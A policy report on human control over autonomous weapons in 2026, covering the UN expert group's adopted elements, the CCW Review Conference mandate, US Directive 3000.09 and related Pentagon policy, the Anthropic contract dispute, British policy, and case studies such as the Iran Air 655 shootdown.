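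The Group finished its work in the first week of September 2026. That Thursday, in den Bosch circulated a revision without the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. According to an automatic transcript of that day's meeting, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. He therefore dropped the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss. Armenia would have liked the text to address the risk of such weapons being diverted after a transfer.

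On Friday evening the delegates stopped the clock, a diplomatic device for finishing late without missing the deadline, and adopted the report that night, officially on 4 September. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening provisions that had wide support (*UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing*, 2026). The following week, at a preparatory meeting where in den Bosch presented the result, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, meeting transcript).

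The table compares the December draft with the adopted elements as participants and observers described them.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Elements adopted on 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the standard | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", in the American delegate's words |
| Law that control should serve | International law, humanitarian law in particular | Humanitarian law only, according to Human Rights Watch; "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to in den Bosch |
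| Manufacture and transfer | States refrain from both if the weapon cannot comply with the law | Dropped |
| Design and development | States take the rules into account at these stages too | Dropped, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethical considerations | Commanders give them "due regard" | Dropped, according to Human Rights Watch and Panama |
| Changes the weapon makes to its mission | Significant changes need human intervention | Missing, according to France |
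| Reviews of modified weapons | States review modifications that significantly affect targeting or effects | Missing, according to France; the United States says time ran out |
| Capabilities and effects | States ensure that these "are understood" | The use and effects "can be understood", according to in den Bosch |

The last change is small, but it makes the requirement easier for an army to meet. In den Bosch explained that nobody can guarantee understanding, so the text now requires only that understanding be possible. Under the December wording, an inspector could have questioned operators and found that they did not know how their weapon failed. The army could now respond to such a finding by saying that the manual was available to them.

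Human Rights Watch also lists predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the references dropped from the final report. None of these words was in the December draft. On 2 September, Mexico welcomed the introduction of three of them, according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), so they seem to have been added during 2026 and removed within days of that meeting. Although states could not agree on them, explainability and traceability are both worth writing into a requirement, because explainability would help an operator see why the software picked a person and traceability would help an investigator reconstruct what happened.

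These accounts do not show whether the adopted report kept the limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. In den Bosch said that the elements specify how people exercise control and judgement and include measures for doing so, while Panama regretted that some practical guidance on this was missing. Before citing the limits as agreed, a drafter should check the report, which the UN's disarmament office lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

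States did gain a more precise description of the weapons. According to the UN transcript, in den Bosch read out the Group's understanding of it hours before the adoption. The description depends on what a system is capable of, regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. A weapon with an autonomous mode would therefore fall under the description even if its operator normally approves each shot, which addresses a difficulty raised by drones such as the Altius.

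He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which American policy uses for semi-autonomous weapons. It means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of object and the weapon selects which members of it to strike, the weapon counts as autonomous. A swarm sent against a formation of tanks that scouts have seen would presumably count as semi-autonomous. It remains unclear whether it still would once the tanks had scattered among other vehicles.

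### Arguments over the standard

In March 2026 more than 70 states supported a binding standard of either "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control", from a weapon's design to its use. Human Rights Watch (2025) treats the two phrases as related and has kept campaigning for the first. ThePrint reports In den Bosch's summary of the legal argument for a new rule, which is that humanitarian law places duties on states and individuals but not on machines, and this may leave a gap in accountability. Austria is concerned that without a common rule each government will interpret the existing law for itself.

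The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants limits that do not depend on interpreting an adjective such as "meaningful". In a paper for the August session, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and tanks. These weapons could not attack a house even if fighters had moved into it, and a sensor would be likely to misjudge whether they had. An inspector could check compliance by reading the weapon's target list.

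Supporters of human control also disagree about how direct it must be. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, in den Bosch asked delegations in 2025 whether "context-appropriate" meant that people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selected a target. The answer seems to have been yes, because Italy described the adopted elements as recognising control exercised "directly or indirectly". Under that reading, a commander who sets the search area an hour before the attack could claim to have exercised control.

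The United States says existing law requires no separate standard of control. In its view, humanitarian law already demands human judgement in distinction, proportionality and precaution, and the commanders, operators and officials who use or approve a weapon already bear responsibility. American delegates also argue that a fixed standard would handicap armed forces against enemies who ignore it. They say the right amount of human input depends on the situation, and a system defending against a heavy drone attack may need less than a loitering munition in a city. In March 2026 the delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

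That wording would test the user's state of mind. An officer who sincerely trusts a faulty targeting program has acted in good faith. "Care" might oblige her to check the program's output, but the phrase doesn't specify how thoroughly. The American objection to a single threshold is reasonable, but "context-appropriate" never set one. It varies with the circumstances, as does "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in Directive 3000.09. The real difference is that a person can exercise judgment by deciding to launch a weapon and then have no influence over it, whereas control normally implies some influence over what the weapon does. The word order in "control and human judgment" may reflect this dispute, since "human" now describes only the judgment. The Lieber Institute article credits the American approach with flexibility, but warns that it could become a formality without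 minimum review procedures and more explainable systems.

Russia accepts the principle of human control but rejects any common way of applying it. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that control helps ensure compliance with humanitarian law, but that each state should choose its own forms and methods. Under that approach, a government could satisfy the principle by declaring that it had done so. The delegate also saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that attacks cause.

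Türkiye joined the consensus only after stating its interpretation of the text for the record. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control of a weapon. She understood "must" in the text as restating a state's existing obligations. Türkiye also opposed using the elements as the basis for a binding treaty. A campaigner or lawyer who cites the elements as an agreed international standard will probably hear this statement quoted in reply.

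China's position sounds closer to the campaigners'. Its delegates say that autonomous weapons must always remain under human control, and they support a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe". But the ban China proposed in 2022 would apply only to weapons with all five features listed in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026): they are lethal, nobody can intervene while they operate, nobody can terminate them, their effects are indiscriminate, and they evolve in an uncontrolled way. A weapon that hunted people and could not be recalled would escape the ban if its software never changed. Requiring indiscriminate effects also makes the proposal nearly redundant, because existing law already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Other autonomous weapons would need only "appropriate" human involvement, which the article interprets as closer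 to a human on the loop than to human approval of every target.

### The votes and the Review Conference

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons are only recommendations. It adopted the first two in 2023 and 2024 and a third, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), in December 2025. In the preliminary vote on the 2025 resolution in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, 156 states voted in favour, the United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained. In October 2026 the committee approved another resolution, and 163 states supported its call to negotiate an instrument, according to a Red Cross statement quoted in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

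Support for negotiations also grew inside the convention. At the Group's meeting in September 2025, 39 states called for immediate negotiations based on the rolling text. By August 2026 more than 70 were ready to negotiate, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), and after the final session Human Rights Watch counted 76. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the convention, which has 128, but under a consensus rule a majority is not enough to open negotiations.

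The convention's parties met in Geneva for their five-yearly Review Conference from 16 to 20 November 2026, and the talks ran through the night into 21 November. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on binding rules, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that more than 100 states favoured a treaty, that Russia obstructed tougher limits by dragging out the talks, and that the United States did not support binding rules either.

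The conference compromised on a mandate to "develop" an instrument because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Group of Governmental Experts now has two years to develop it and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

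The new mandate goes further than the last one, which called only for elements. But it leaves the main disagreement unresolved, since the same states can withhold consensus again in 2028.

States could instead negotiate outside the convention, and Stop Killer Robots has urged governments to start at once with every willing state. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against moving the talks outside the convention, because splitting them between several forums could deepen the divisions among states. A treaty among willing states could define human control strictly, but the United States and Russia would probably stay out of it. For now, a government that wants a maximum search time, a working recall or a minimum period for approving a target has to put it in its own rules.

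## What national rules require, above all in the United States

American policy allows a weapon to choose and attack targets by itself if senior officials have approved the weapon beforehand. The rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an internal policy that the department can change without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days. Searches in early December 2026 found no published update, so this report uses the 2023 text.

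### The standard for every weapon

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether lethal or not. It does not cover mines, cyber weapons, unarmed drones or software that isn't a weapon system. Designers must ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "target selection" but not "appropriate", and the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the directive. A commander who considers what a weapon will do and then launches it can meet the standard even if nobody approves its targets.

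Some of the detailed requirements are firmer. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off or obtain further input from the operator. A weapon that exceeded its limits because a message didn't get through, as the unmanned ambulance did in Hepworth and colleagues' example, would break this rule. But the directive sets no maximum for the period or the area. If a commander intends a munition to search 100 square kilometres for two hours, the munition complies with this part of the directive as long as it stays within that area and stops on time.

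The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. They must also show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The technology and its data sources must be explainable by "relevant personnel", who might be engineers at a test centre. Designers do not have to show the operator why the weapon selected a particular target.

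### The senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, once before formal development and once before fielding (putting it into operational use). Three officials must agree each time: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second-highest military officer, and a third official who differs between the two reviews. The table lists the main points they must verify.

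| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations of the weapon, its controls and the training show that people can exercise it |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
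| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed their review |

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that the officials approved. The directive doesn't specify how large a difference is substantial, so whoever makes that judgment has a lot of influence over how often software that changes every few months is reviewed.

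Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard from sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that protect deployed drones and unmanned vessels, again firing only at objects.
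- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

Exempt weapons still have to meet the general standard and undergo testing. Officials must also document why a weapon qualifies for an exemption, before development and again before fielding.

The first exemption depends on intention. The U.S. Department of Defense defines a weapon as autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets without further input, but as semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone with the software to do both could fit either definition. According to Just Security, some weapons that the United States has fielded as semi-autonomous are able to act autonomously, and only policy makes them semi-autonomous. Commanders need specific approval to use such a weapon autonomously. The same drone would count as autonomous under the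 UN experts' understanding of September 2026.

Any of the four officials involved can also ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define that need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to publish the waiver. The general standard and the testing duties still apply. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the process or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how often it conducts or waives reviews.

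The munition that searches a square for radars would need both approvals, because a type of radar is not a specific group of targets. Once the officials had approved the munition, it could attack a radar without anyone confirming the target. The reviewers would probably never learn of the operator who has 20 seconds to approve a strike on a named man, because a guided bomb aimed at a house is at most a semi-autonomous weapon and the software that supplied the man's name is not a weapon.

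### What the tests have to establish

The armed services must test a weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to it, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. After the first operational tests, they must keep collecting data and test further changes to make sure updates haven't degraded a critical safety feature. These duties apply whichever procurement route the weapon takes, including an accelerated one.

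The directive gives no figure for an acceptable error rate. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and reasonably adds that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. It leaves the programme and its reviewers to decide what is acceptable. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so other documents may contain figures.

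The testing of people has a similar gap. Before fielding a weapon, the services have to demonstrate that the controls and training allow operators to exercise judgment, but they do not have to measure how often operators catch errors. A weapon could therefore pass even if its operators understood the controls but approved every target.

### Official assurances about the human in the loop

Pentagon spokesmen describe a stricter rule than the one in the directive. In June 2026 an official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets (Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). In February the spokesman Sean Parnell had said the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without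 human involvement" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

The directive requires neither of these things. Its exemptions for supervised defences cover weapons with a human only on the loop. Michael Horowitz, who had written about meaningful human control with Scharre and was a Pentagon official by 2023, said at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

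The statements may still be accurate if read narrowly. An official points out in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) that not every autonomous weapon uses AI, so an automatic gun that follows fixed rules would not contradict a claim about "AI technologies". Launching a munition could count as the "critical" decision, and the choice of which radar to attack an hour later as a detail. "Human involvement" could mean that somebody pressed the launch button. Anyone who wants to hold the Pentagon to these assurances should ask which decisions are critical and whether a weapon can fire if the operator does nothing.

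A press statement also describes the department's current practice, which the department can change without telling anyone. If it changes the directive, however, the law requires it to inform Congress.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedures the armed forces use to decide what to fire at. It did not announce the change. The document is not classified, but the latest public version dates from 2018. Bloomberg obtained a copy of the new version and reported on it in June.

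A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. It envisions a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that American forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress. NDTV's report calls this the most explicit sign so far that the Pentagon is focused on removing humans from life-and-death decisions.

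That interpretation may read too much into the quoted passages, which are about the future and use the word "may". "Actions" could include sending a drone to take a second look as well as firing a missile. Doctrine also doesn't exempt a weapon from the directive, so a new autonomous weapon for attack would still need its two approvals or a waiver. The chapter matters more for decision support, which the directive doesn't cover. If software starts to nominate targets and assign launchers while people only monitor it, the human role in most of the steps before firing will have changed without any weapon being reviewed.

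The chapter says that relying on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and that commanders need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply them. Elsewhere, the new edition has more on reducing civilian harm. The Pentagon approved it weeks after announcing an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision came out of a multiyear process. It is unclear whether it reflects anything learned in Iran.

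### The June memorandum and the overdue revision

Trump ordered the revision of the directive on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The revision was due by 3 September, and the Pentagon has to review the directive every year from then on. The new text must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's wider policy of speeding up the use of AI and removing unnecessary barriers to deploying it.

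The memorandum does not require human approval or "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its nearest equivalent is controllability, defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it as needed. Having a person on the loop could satisfy that, and so might having someone review the results after a strike and adjust the software. The memorandum does make commanders accountable for civil liberties and requires AI systems to be reliable and well tested. The revision could still keep the human-judgment standard, but the memorandum does not require it.

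Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona was concerned mainly about haste. A week after the memorandum, he wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or made commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). When a new text appears, it will be worth checking whether it keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and both senior reviews, and whether it expands the exemptions and waivers.

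The Pentagon may have finished the revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, but it could not lawfully keep the revision from Congress for long. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the defence act for 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, describing the change and giving the reasons for it. Another law requires a yearly report to the committees, until the end of 2029, on the autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed.

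Meanwhile the department is preparing to buy many more such weapons. On 30 September Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, which is to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Its managers will try a new procurement process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, and the army has orders to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by the 2028 fiscal year. An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Buying more weapons in less time will put pressure on the review process, in which the same few officials must approve each weapon twice.

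### How closely AI projects follow the existing guidelines

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a rare review of Pentagon AI projects on 14 October. It surveyed ten officials working on ten of more than 300 projects. Some projects identify targets automatically, and others process surveillance or support tactical decisions. The auditors asked how far the officials followed six principles for responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memo.

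Most of the ten teams had taken at least initial steps, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But four said that their project requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, which is arguably a good sign, since a team that looks for risks should find some.

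Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some were still at an early stage. The principles are also not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, described the memo as something the department had signalled people should implement, rather than an instruction. Directive 3000.09 is binding, and it requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's responsible AI strategy and a monitoring regime to be in place before the senior officials approve an autonomous weapon for fielding. If any of the three officials who didn't know about monitoring were working on such a weapon, they would have to learn about it before the weapon could be approved.

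More worrying, the division that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. The auditors thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. They recommended that it address the shortage and more clearly define the responsibilities and meeting schedule of the office that oversees AI. Because the human-judgment standard depends on case-by-case interpretation, projects need advice from people who know how to interpret it, and three people can't advise 300 projects in any depth.

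### Proposals in Congress

Congress could write a requirement into law that the Pentagon could not change. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons for the 2027 defence bill. Those rules will not bind the armed forces unless the Senate and House agree on one text and the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto.

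Besides restraining the Pentagon, the committee's bill would authorise a separate command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget and the authority to conduct operational tests (Section 917). In October only the Senate's version contained that section, and National Law Review described its inclusion in the final bill as uncertain. The provisions on autonomous weapons remain proposals until a bill becomes law.

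### The dispute over Anthropic's contract

Because the directive does not generally require human approval, a supplier's contract can be stricter than Pentagon policy. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to keep such a contract. The Pentagon had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, and later insisted that the model be available for all lawful uses. Anthropic says in a court filing that it agreed to drop every restriction except those on the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

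In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to require "any lawful use" terms from AI suppliers. Anthropic refused. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

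The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful military uses to allow, and to the risk that restrictions built into a model could hamper an operation. It did not argue that it wanted weapons with no human involvement. The June memorandum made part of this general policy by requiring that no company be able to block, disable or secretly alter an AI system on which American forces depend. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the three officials who approve an autonomous weapon before development. He told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits are much wider than the two that Anthropic says it kept, and only the contract drafts could show which account is right.

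Anthropic argues that Congress wrote the supply-chain law to guard against hostile foreign actors, and that the government's reading would let it treat any contractor as a risk. It also says the Pentagon bypassed the law's protections for companies, denied Anthropic due process and retaliated against it for its public statements on AI safety.

The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon relied on two statutes. On 27 August the district court in California struck down the designation made under a law about adversaries compromising military systems, and found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers manipulation by "any person" and requires no hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW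 Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. It also found that the dispute arose from the refused contract term, not from Anthropic's public advocacy.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the petition was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the petition because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon may exclude Claude from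 its contracts, while the California court's injunction still blocks the broader ban.

Other suppliers have kept similar wording. OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the contracts contain that limit, the Pentagon will evidently accept some restrictions of this kind. But the limit's effect depends largely on how the contracts define "direct" and on who decides whether a use is permitted.

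Whoever wins, a contract is a weak way to require human control, because it binds only one supplier and the customer can turn to another. The Pentagon's preferred term, "any lawful use", adds no requirement for human approval, since it would cover an autonomous weapon that had passed the senior review. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare might not have covered software that recommends targets to a person. The Pentagon used the company's models to support operations in Iran even after the talks had collapsed.

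### Britain's standard

The British Ministry of Defence has also avoided a general human-in-the-loop rule. Its 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. The ministry gave the example of a ship whose defences may have to fire at incoming hypersonic missiles faster than anyone could react.

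In practice, the British and American standards could allow much the same weapons, although the British one sounds stricter because the ministry ruled out weapons that attack without such involvement. A commander who sets the area and the two-hour window for a radar-hunting munition has arguably been involved in the British sense and exercised judgment in the American one. The government's 2013 assurance to Parliament that British weapons would always operate under human control could also allow such a munition, since control may end at launch. An inspector can check more under the American directive, because it names the officials who must approve a weapon and lists what they must verify.

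## Where the decision is made, in four cases from combat

The officer who approves an attack may be the last person who could have stopped it. Or the officer may have had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, while an analyst who went home hours earlier could have prevented the attack by looking at a recent photograph. To find out which, an investigator can start from the harm and work backwards through everyone involved, asking what the machine showed each person, how long they had, what they could check without relying on that output, and whether they could refuse in practice.

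A person could have changed the outcome if they had access to a sign of the error, had time to examine it, and could have delayed the attack by refusing. The sign must have existed at the time, because almost any mistaken attack looks avoidable once people know what it hit.

The table applies these questions to four cases. Official inquiries published findings on the airliner and the Tornado, but much of the evidence on Gaza and Minab comes from anonymous sources.

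| | Iran Air 655, 1988 | British Tornado, 2003 | Lavender in Gaza, from 2023 | School in Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine showed | A climbing aircraft; on a separate display, a stray military code | A missile heading for the battery | A person marked as a suspected militant | A military site, from an old classification |
| Time available | 3 minutes 40 seconds for the captain | About a minute | About 20 seconds, according to one officer; disputed | Unknown for this target |
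| Independent check | Radar altitude, against the crew's spoken reports | A transponder query, which got no reply | Disputed | Recent satellite images |
| Refusal | Practical for a short time; the captain had already held fire once | Possible, but the crew thought a missile was about to hit them | Possible for single names | Unknown |
| Outcome | 290 people died | Two airmen died | No agreed count | More than 150 people died |

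### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport. The cruiser shot it down with two missiles about seven minutes after takeoff.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the American inquiry, compared the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the ship's radar and combat computer system, in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988). The tapes show that the aircraft kept climbing until the missiles hit it. Its transponder, which answers electronic queries with a code, sent only a type of code that both civil and military aircraft use. Yet the crew told Captain Will Rogers that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the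 ship.

The F-14 report probably began with a badly designed control. The identification supervisor used a separate display to query transponders. He selected the airliner as it left the runway, but the display accepted replies only from a zone that he had to move by hand to follow the aircraft, and the zone stayed over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there probably answered with a code that the navy associated with Iranian F-14s, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried the signal to the ship. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen in front of the captain.

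No equipment fault explains the mistaken altitude reports. When the aircraft was inside 15 nautical miles, a petty officer began to call out that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that he was convinced he was under attack and unconsciously made the data fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without looking at the readout in front of him. He told the inquiry that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

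*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good machine advice because it comes from a machine. It says that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The inquiry doesn't support the claim that Aegis identified the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the findings that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft. Aegis supplied the correct altitude and code, and people had to interpret them. There is also little sign that the crew distrusted the machine. The adviser didn't look at it because he trusted his shipmates, and the one reading the crew seized on was the stray military code.

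Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. For much of that time he was watching the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment off the consoles. The aircraft did not answer repeated warnings, probably because its pilot was not listening to the emergency frequency, and Rogers could not have established in that time that it was an airliner. But the adviser had 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and the decision, which was enough to read the aircraft's altitude, a task that takes a second or two.

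Rogers could refuse to fire, at least for a while. He had told his superior that he meant to fire at 20 nautical miles, but then held fire because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. He believed that waiting much longer would expose his ship to attack. His superior, aboard another vessel, had agreed to the plan on condition that Rogers warned the aircraft first. The superior's approval added little as a check, because he had no live data link to the Vincennes and relied on the same mistaken reports.

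Others nearby read the situation differently. An officer on the Vincennes saw the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and told Rogers it might be commercial. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles to the east, the captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, judged the aircraft no threat and turned his attention elsewhere.

The last chance to change the outcome was probably when the adviser could have checked the descent, though the senior officers disagreed about how much it mattered. Crowe thought a correct altitude would not have settled the issue, since a climbing aircraft could still have attacked. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's computer system alone. The false descent made an ambiguous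 contact seem to be attacking when Rogers felt he could wait no longer, although Crowe is right that climbing did not prove the aircraft harmless.

The tapes also corrected the official story. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe at first announced that the plane was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its air corridor. It was inside the corridor. Several of the crew remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, and Fogarty traced one such memory to a reading taken 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the airliner was falling into the sea. Without the tapes, the inquiry would have had several sincere witnesses agreeing that the airliner had been descending before the missile struck, when it had not. Even so, the system kept no recoverable record of what Rogers and his adviser did at their consoles.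 A military has to save what decision-makers had on their screens if it wants to know whether its approvals work.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, shot down two aircraft from their own side. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Both crew members died.

According to a summary of the board of inquiry that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen stood for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried the track's transponder and got no answer, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without its crew knowing. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

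The crew could check very little else. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and did not have the wider picture of the airspace. The lack of a transponder reply was also consistent with the system's classification, since missiles don't carry transponders. The crew could have refused to fire, and the board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they would have had to hold fire while what they took for a missile came towards them.

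Someone could have prevented the attack before the war, when doing so would have taken much less courage. The criteria for labelling an object as an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, but could have been limited to the threats Iraq was likely to pose. Training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and included little on spotting false alarms.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired. The launch directly followed the officer's order, but nobody had decided to shoot at that track.

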